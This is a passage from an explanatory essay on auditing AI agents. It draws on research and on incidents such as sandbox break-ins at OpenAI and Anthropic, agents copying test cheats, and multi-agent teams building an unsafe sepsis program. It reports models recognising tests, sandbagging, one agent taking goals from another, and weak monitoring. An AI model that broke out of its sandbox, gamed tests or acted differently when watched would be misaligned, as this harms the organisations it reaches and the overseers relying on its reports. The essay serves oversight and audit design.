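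Copying would make the invoice agents' harmful actions come in bursts. An average of five a day could mean none for 19 days and 100 on the twentieth, far more than an approver expecting a handful could examine carefully. A cap on total daily payments to new accounts would still limit the money lost to those accounts, however many agents misbehave.

These experiments involved only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But something similar has happened outside experiments. OpenAI found that during the incident at Hugging Face, agents adopted goals from one another, and one that had doubted whether the attack was allowed continued when another told it to go ahead.

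Each agent in a team can also leave a problem for others to handle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

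With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. Each agent followed its manager's instructions, but nobody asked any of them whether the whole program was safe.

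Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification that every agent received. That arrangement was also the most reliable on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but there Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different job.

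People divide responsibility in a similar way. At OpenAI, one group saw the warning signs in May, and another group that didn't know about those signs handled the incident in July. OpenAI's new procedures specify which teams must respond to an alarm and who can stop a test, which is close to appointing a safety lead.

This remedy requires somebody with authority over all the agents, and nobody has that authority if the invoice agent negotiates with suppliers' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can cover.

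### What ordinary permissions would have prevented

Ordinary permissions would have prevented most of these incidents. A login that worked only on test data would have saved Lemkin's database. Claude could not have sent the false tip from a browser that could read pages but not submit forms, or one that could open only practice websites.

The network block that was supposed to be in place would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins. Before such a test, someone can check the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and start the test only once that attempt fails. This check takes minutes and doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

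The Hugging Face break-in, the most severe incident of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models, is different because the limit was in place and somebody had tested it. If a model can find unknown flaws in the sandbox, a company also needs monitoring that works separately from the sandbox and someone who will stop the agent when that monitoring raises an alert. OpenAI had much of this technology but wasn't using it on the tests that needed it most.

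These cases support the calibration argument's first premise, that harm passes through actions somebody can identify. The damage went through network connections, web forms and a database command, all of which software can check. The cases support the second premise less well, because the checks were missing, switched off or ignored. Such faults are cheap to fix, which is encouraging for a company with an ordinary agent. But the companies involved know more about AI agents than almost anyone, so the failures are a reason for caution about relying on safeguards in general.

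### Why lists of incidents can't give a rate

These incidents don't show how often agents cause harm. Calculating a rate requires a count of harmful events and a count of all the times agents were at work, and public incident lists have neither. Nobody reports the bills an agent pays correctly, and many failures go unreported because nobody notices them. For example, two organisations didn't know that Claude had broken into them.

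The number of known incidents depends on how each database groups them. AI Incident Database's *Claude* page has an entry for a single company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into, while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) groups break-ins at three organisations into one entry. Companies that search their records also have more incidents to disclose, which can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one.

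Anthropic, unusually, reported how many records it searched, but the incident rate depends on which collection one uses. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate applies to an invoice agent, because the larger collection includes many tasks in which Claude could not reach the internet and the smaller one covers hacking tests with safeguards off. A company that wants a rate for its own agent has to log everything the agent does and have people check a random sample, including actions that raised no alarm.

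## What a third-party audit of an AI agent can establish

A company that logs everything its agent does and checks a sample can estimate its own error rate, but its customers and insurers have to take its word for the result. A third-party audit gives them an outsider's account. Auditors can usually establish what an agent had permission to do and whether the company followed its own rules. They find it harder to predict how the agent will behave, and no affordable amount of testing can rule out a rare disaster.

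### Auditing the invoice agent

Suppose an insurer asks for an audit before it will cover fraud losses caused by the invoice agent. The company and the auditor first agree on the scope, which should include the model, its tools and credentials, the guardrail, the bank's payment limits and the people who approve payments. An auditor who examined only the model would learn little about the risk of fraud, because the strongest controls are outside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from examining one part.

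They then choose criteria, which have to be specific enough for the company to fail. An auditor can test whether the agent's login can edit supplier records, or whether unsupervised payments to new accounts ever exceed $1,000 a day, but not whether the agent is "secure".

The auditor needs access to the system's settings and logs, the staff, and a test copy with the same model and permissions. Interviews are useful because practice can differ from procedure. For example, the company's manual may require a phone call for every change of bank details, but a busy clerk may have stopped making the calls.

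An auditor can test permissions quickly by logging in with the agent's credentials, trying to edit a supplier's record and checking whether the system refuses. Testing behaviour takes many more trials. If 17% of fraudulent bills get through and the auditor sends fifty, the agent will pay about eight or nine. If it pays none, the auditor can be reasonably confident only that fewer than about 6% of such bills would get through. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if each bill had a 5.8% chance of getting through, there would still be a 5% chance that all fifty failed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to send 299 bills and have none paid. For a rate below one in 10,000, it would take nearly 30,000. These figures also assume that real fraudsters send the same kinds of bill as the auditor, though they have good reason to send different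 ones.

The auditor then lets the company correct factual errors in a draft before delivering the findings. The insurer may get the full report and the public only a summary, since a detailed account of how to fool the agent would help fraudsters. Finally, the company fixes the faults and the auditor repeats the failed tests. The auditor can't force the company to fix anything, but the insurer can refuse to cover the company until it does.

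### Following rules, behaving well and being safe enough

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, test what the agent actually does, or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. To check the rule that a manager signs every payment above $5,000, the auditor might sample sixty such payments, find a signature on each and report full compliance. If the agent has been splitting large bills into smaller payments that need no signature, the sample will not include them. The auditor might discover this by sending the agent a large bill while the manager is away, if they think of trying it.

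Judging the remaining risk also requires deciding which losses are tolerable. An auditor can report that the guardrail leaves an average loss of $1,700 a day, but whether to accept that loss is up to the people who would bear it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims about the most capable models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. Her objection applies much less to the invoice agent,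 because a claim about a $1,000 cap is precise enough to confirm or refute.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers, so that readers can distinguish a brief check from a deep investigation. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
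|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote use of the system, with safety classifiers on or off, and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, incident records and interviews across the company | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
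| AAL-3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

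In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need substantial research first. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

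An AAL-1 audit of a released product would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which started in an internal test. Such an audit focuses on one system and gives little information about how the company uses its models internally.

Price also matters to smaller companies. With its guardrail working, the invoice agent still loses its company about $620,000 a year, so an AAL-1 audit could cost as much as all the losses it might prevent. The company would do better to pay for a short audit of its own permissions and payment limits and rely on the developer's audit for the model.

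### Independence and the quality of evidence

An expensive audit can still be worthless if the auditor shares the agent's blind spots or relies on records that somebody has altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade audits of agents from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Control of the auditor.** An agent that reviews itself gets 0, and an outside firm paid by the company gets 2. For a 3, a third party has to appoint and pay the auditor, with enforceable rights of access.
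- **Shared components.** An auditing AI with the same model, guardrails and hosting as the agent gets 0. An auditor with no AI component in common with the agent can get 3, as can one that relies on fixed checks in ordinary code.
- **Evidence.** The agent's own account gets 0 and logs that its provider could alter get 1. Signed logs get 2 if an outsider could detect later changes, and records get 3 if secure hardware also prevents the provider from fabricating them.

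The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the agent's model to assess the agent's own reports.

The procedure has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools and credentials, maps who pays and instructs whom, identifies shared components, grades the important records and attacks the agent with test cases. A named person, never an AI system, then decides on the opinion and signs it, and the published report includes the three grades. If the company won't reveal which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1.

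Ghanem and Al-Bander work through the case of a procurement agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records. They calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed, using the same reasoning about common causes as in the earlier example of two guardrails. Suppose an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family. If each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause, the second agent catches only about 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, perhaps because its managers would rather not hear the rest. The share of missed faults that the audit brings to light is then

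0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%.

The table gives their results for several kinds of audit and fault.

| Auditor | Grades for control, components and evidence | Planted text hides a problem | Duplicate invoice with changed payee | Staff rewrite the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
| Outside firm, different model, fixed checks and protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% |
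| Regulator's auditor, otherwise the same | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from assumptions rather than real audits, so their order matters more than their exact values. For the invoice agent, hiring an outside firm would barely help detect fraudulent bills if the firm used the same model. Matching every bill to a purchase order with ordinary code would help far more. Switching to another vendor's model may help less than buyers hope, since a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

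Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete. In one collection of web records that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss, 74 had valid digital fingerprints even though the software had stopped reading each page at its size limit. A protected log of the invoice agent's payments could omit every change to a supplier's bank details. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the software finished reading, what the record was drawn from and what it left out.

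### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside auditor can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the claim in an Anthropic risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and crude to reveal much about the risk. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, so the review seems to have led to at least some follow-up.

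The next review, in October, assessed whether misaligned models (those with aims their developer didn't intend) could cause catastrophic harm. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, so they did none of the testing that even AAL-1 includes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

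This is a problem for the calibration argument. If a model is low-risk mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the low-risk finding doesn't apply to a more capable successor with the same safeguards.

METR had much deeper access in November, when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Only someone with access to the private version could have discovered that it differed from the public one. In its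 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, the public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR's judgement about what the redacted evidence means, which is the situation Cotra wants to avoid.

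### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had narrower terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their findings, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted. Their 91-page report includes an appendix on their methods but not the prompts or code they used.

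OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. They could study how the agents cooperated that week, but OpenAI's earlier decisions to continue testing despite warning signs fell outside that period, so the public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. A narrow scope can protect a company from awkward findings even if nothing is redacted, though the short period also made it possible to publish within weeks.

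The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log every case in which agents act against their users' intentions, and outsiders to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. In May, METR documented 44 such incidents using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Such an investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and work out whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts. The six days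 at OpenAI were much closer to this narrower kind of investigation.

### A small field that needs permission

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 prominent agents it covered. Some of those developers may have commissioned tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

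Few people can audit AI agents. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a single nonprofit has examined most of the largest American developers. Any flaw in its methods could affect all of those assessments. Anthropic is somewhat expanding the range of evaluators it uses. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that it also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

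Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models and no shares in the company they evaluate. But people with that expertise often have friends at the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

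METR's reviews are fairly good evidence that it will criticise Anthropic, and the two most critical ones appeared after Gyges wrote. But they don't resolve the point about authority. METR had much more access in November than in October because Anthropic chose to grant it, and Anthropic could cut it back. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but government supervisors don't need the bank's permission to be there.

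Deep access also creates a security risk, because attackers can then steal secrets from the auditor's computers too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

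### Models that recognise a test

An agent that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in normal use. Anthropic's August risk report lists this among its limitations and warns that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If an auditor sends fifty fraudulent bills within an hour, all from suppliers with no history, the model could easily detect the test. It might then refuse all fifty and still pay a similar bill the following week.

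A model can also behave worse when it believes its situation isn't real, as may have happened in Anthropic's four test incidents. An auditor who tells a model that a test is only an exercise may therefore see behaviour that the model would avoid in real work.

Auditors can make a test harder for the model to recognize by hiding test bills among real ones. The test bills can be copies of genuine suppliers' bills, with payments going to an account the auditor controls so that no money is lost. At AAL-2 and above, auditors could also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Tests of permissions don't have this problem, because the limits hold whether or not the model detects the test.

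### Agents that keep too few records

Auditors also need to reconstruct what an agent did, and many agents are poorly equipped for this. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) examined 13 open-source agents and scored how well someone could investigate an incident afterwards. The score covers what the agent logs, how long the logs last, whether anyone could tamper with them, and whether changes to the agent's instructions and tools are recorded. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that search a collection of documents to answer questions scored lowest, averaging 21.0.

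These scores reflect the agents' documented designs. A company that installs one can add better logging, but it has to do so before anything goes wrong. If the invoice agent's log shows a $4,000 payment but not the bill the model had read, an auditor can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, which would require different remedies.

### How long a finding lasts

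An audit describes the system the auditor examined, which may no longer exist by the time the findings appear. METR's review of research risks, published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that rate, the company would release about 30 models between one annual audit and the next. Even a three-week audit would often finish after a newer model had come out. A company that uses an agent can partly avoid this problem by staying with the audited model for as long as the developer offers it.

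An agent's permissions can also change while its model stays the same. To catch this, Dutta and Moharir propose keeping a structured list of everything an agent can access and do, which software can compare from one version to the next. When they made 33 changes to the lists for their 13 agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, the software identified all of them. But it can only detect changes that are recorded in the list, so a company that forgets to record a new permission would get no warning.

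Continuous auditing, which supporters of audits propose, is a good way to keep findings from going out of date. Brundage and colleagues would occasionally review slow-moving matters in depth, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and would run a new review after any major release or serious incident. They would use constant automated checks for whatever changes fastest. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed.

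For the invoice agent, much of this is practical now. Every night, software could try to edit a supplier record with the agent's login and alert the auditor if it succeeded. Before the company switched models, the auditor could rerun the 299 test bills on the new one, probably within a day. The old bills would gradually become less informative as fraudsters invented new tricks and developers trained their models to resist known ones, so somebody would have to keep writing new bills. At a frontier developer, automated checks could show that a monitor was still running, but people would have to decide whether a more capable model could evade it. The October review needed three people to judge one section of a report, and they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

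## What compulsory audits and inspections have achieved so far

No government has required audits of frontier AI for long enough to show whether they reduce harm. The nearest evidence comes from compulsory checks on factories, workplaces, hiring software, online platforms and aircraft. Some of these checks measurably reduced pollution and injuries. Others produced false reports or almost no reports, and in one case regulators approved an airliner model before two planes of that model crashed within five months of each other.

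### Auditors that factories hire and pay

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules are strict. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for a false report. A factory that submits no audit risks losing its water and electricity.

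Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors needed the repeat business. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the prices factories paid, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, in partnership with the regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly selected about half for four changes:

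- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

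Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some of the other factories, where auditors didn't expect them to. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
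| Readings of any pollutant that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

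The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories discharged cleaner water. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where factories risked a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

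The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increased it, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Because the four changes were tested as a package, it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer.

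### Critical auditors and how to replace them

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it also lets companies choose and pay their auditors. In the first year, 18 of the 19 services audited received negative reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Auditors can evidently be critical of the companies that pay them, although the Gujarat results would lead one to expect flattering reports.

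It is harder to tell how serious the failures were. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. If a service had a 99% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all of them would be only

0.99^178 ≈ 17%.

If one failure is enough for a negative report, nearly every service will get one, and the overall verdict won't distinguish a late form from a serious danger to children. The platforms themselves also supplied some of the compliance benchmarks examined in DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

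The social network X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after FTI gave unfavourable opinions on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets this as a way to avoid carrying out FTI's recommendations. Even if X had other reasons, the change gives auditors at other platforms a reason to be less critical. X could not have replaced its auditor under Gujarat's experimental system.

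The Digital Services Act has had some effect. Auditors who reach a negative opinion must recommend remedies, and platforms publish reports on how they are carrying them out. Compact credits the companies with a great deal of work to comply. Its *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the second round of audits covered 23 services, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found the most negative opinions in content moderation. These findings measure compliance and don't show whether users are safer. In January 2026, Sara Solarova, Branislav Pecher and their co-authors wrote that little was known about how the auditors work or how effective they are.

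### Government inspectors and delegated certification

The best evidence that compulsory checks reduce harm comes from government inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

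The researchers counted injuries using insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so logged injuries could rise even if workers were safer.

The inspections did no detectable damage to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. In testimony to Congress (2012), Levine said the effect on employment was probably between a 0.5% fall and a 5.8% rise, which makes large job losses unlikely. His range for sales was from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so a substantial loss can't be ruled out.

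The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they had no list of the firms in the draw. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect "moderate". A later study avoided the problem by using a federal lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time.

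That 3% includes selected workplaces that inspectors never visited. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The true reduction is therefore probably between a few percent and 10%. That is good value at about $3,400 per federal inspection. The most basic audit Brundage and colleagues propose for a frontier AI developer would cost roughly a hundred times as much.

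Government oversight can fail when the government delegates the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of the certification of new designs. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report.

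The committee found that information held by Boeing did not always reach the FAA. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but didn't pass them on to the agency, Business Jet Traveler reported. They included repeated activation of MCAS, the software that later forced both aircraft's noses down. FAA managers also overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

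Yet the aircraft met the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, as quoted by Good Morning America. The disaster shows that an inspector who has to go through the company to reach the regulator is a weak safeguard. One case doesn't show how often delegated certification fails, and the same system has certified many aircraft that fly safely.

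### A law that employers could decide didn't apply

New York City's audits of hiring software are the closest of these cases to AI agents. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that rely on such software to have it independently audited every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

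For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students each spent up to half an hour per employer looking for audits, as a determined job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published the required notice to applicants. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so publication rates might be higher or lower among other kinds of employer.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same program and have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers gave its scores. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

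The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Withholding the results may have been rational, because a bad ratio carried no penalty under the city's law but could help someone sue for discrimination under another one. The city could fine clients up to $1,500 a day for failing to publish, but only if it detected the violation.

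The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

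More audits appeared over time. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, still few for a city of New York's size.

### From factory chimneys to AI agents

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. This looks feasible for ordinary agents. Many security firms could test whether the invoice agent's login can edit supplier records, so an insurer or regulator could assign one at random and pay it from a fund that insured companies contribute to. Random assignment would be harder for frontier developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while METR alone has assessed most of the largest American AI developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, which would suit AI laboratories. A central fund could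 still pay the auditors even if there were only three or four to choose from.

Re-checking should also work well for an AI agent's permissions, because a second auditor can try the same forbidden action with the same login and should get the same result. Tests of the agent's behaviour are less repeatable. If two honest auditors each sent the invoice agent 50 fraudulent bills, and it paid 17% of such bills on average, one auditor could easily see 5 paid and the other 12 by chance. A bonus for matching the re-check, as in Gujarat, would then reward luck as well as honesty. With 500 bills each, their results would seldom differ by more than about 5 percentage points, so a larger gap would justify an investigation.

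A clear limit makes an audit possible, but it also gives people a number to stay under. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit. If a law allowed invoice agents a miss rate of 5%, and dozens of audits reported 4.8%, the regulator should re-check those first. The 737 MAX is a warning that a product can meet every written requirement and still have a fatal fault they don't cover. This danger is greater with AI agents, because aviation regulators have had decades to learn from crashes, while there is no agreed test for whether a model would undermine human control.

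Publishing audit results is useful only if somebody notices when they are missing. New York has no central collection of audits and no list of employers that must have one. A regulator of AI agents could keep both, so that it could recognize a missing audit as a violation. It would also have to involve developers. New York placed its duties on employers, but most of them rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have enough access to its inner workings and training data for a thorough audit. A company that runs an invoice agent on somebody else's model has the same problem.

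Penalties need to apply before harm becomes extreme. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest measures for the worst polluters, and those were the factories that improved. If AI regulators acted only after a disaster, even honest audits would give developers little reason to fix moderate faults, including those that could become serious in a more capable model.

The evidence that audits and inspections reduce harm comes from injuries and pollution, which are common enough to measure. Fraud losses from invoice agents may also be common enough, but catastrophes from frontier models are so rare that even a very effective audit law might show no measurable benefit for years. Regulators would have to judge such a law by more immediate measures, such as how many staged break-in attempts a laboratory's monitors catch and how quickly staff stop them.

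For ordinary agents, governments could measure the effect of compulsory audits. A regulator that can't audit every company in the first year could choose which to audit first by lottery, then compare their losses with those of companies still waiting. It should count losses from insurance claims, as in the California study, because an audited company that starts keeping proper records will appear to have more incidents if those records are used.

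## Which audits the law now requires, and of whom

A lottery like that would need a law that requires ordinary companies to have their agents audited. The new AI safety laws don't require this, because they apply mainly to the companies that train the most powerful models. Illinois is the only US state that makes those companies hire an outside auditor, and the requirement starts in 2028.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must have an outside audit |
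|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nobody |
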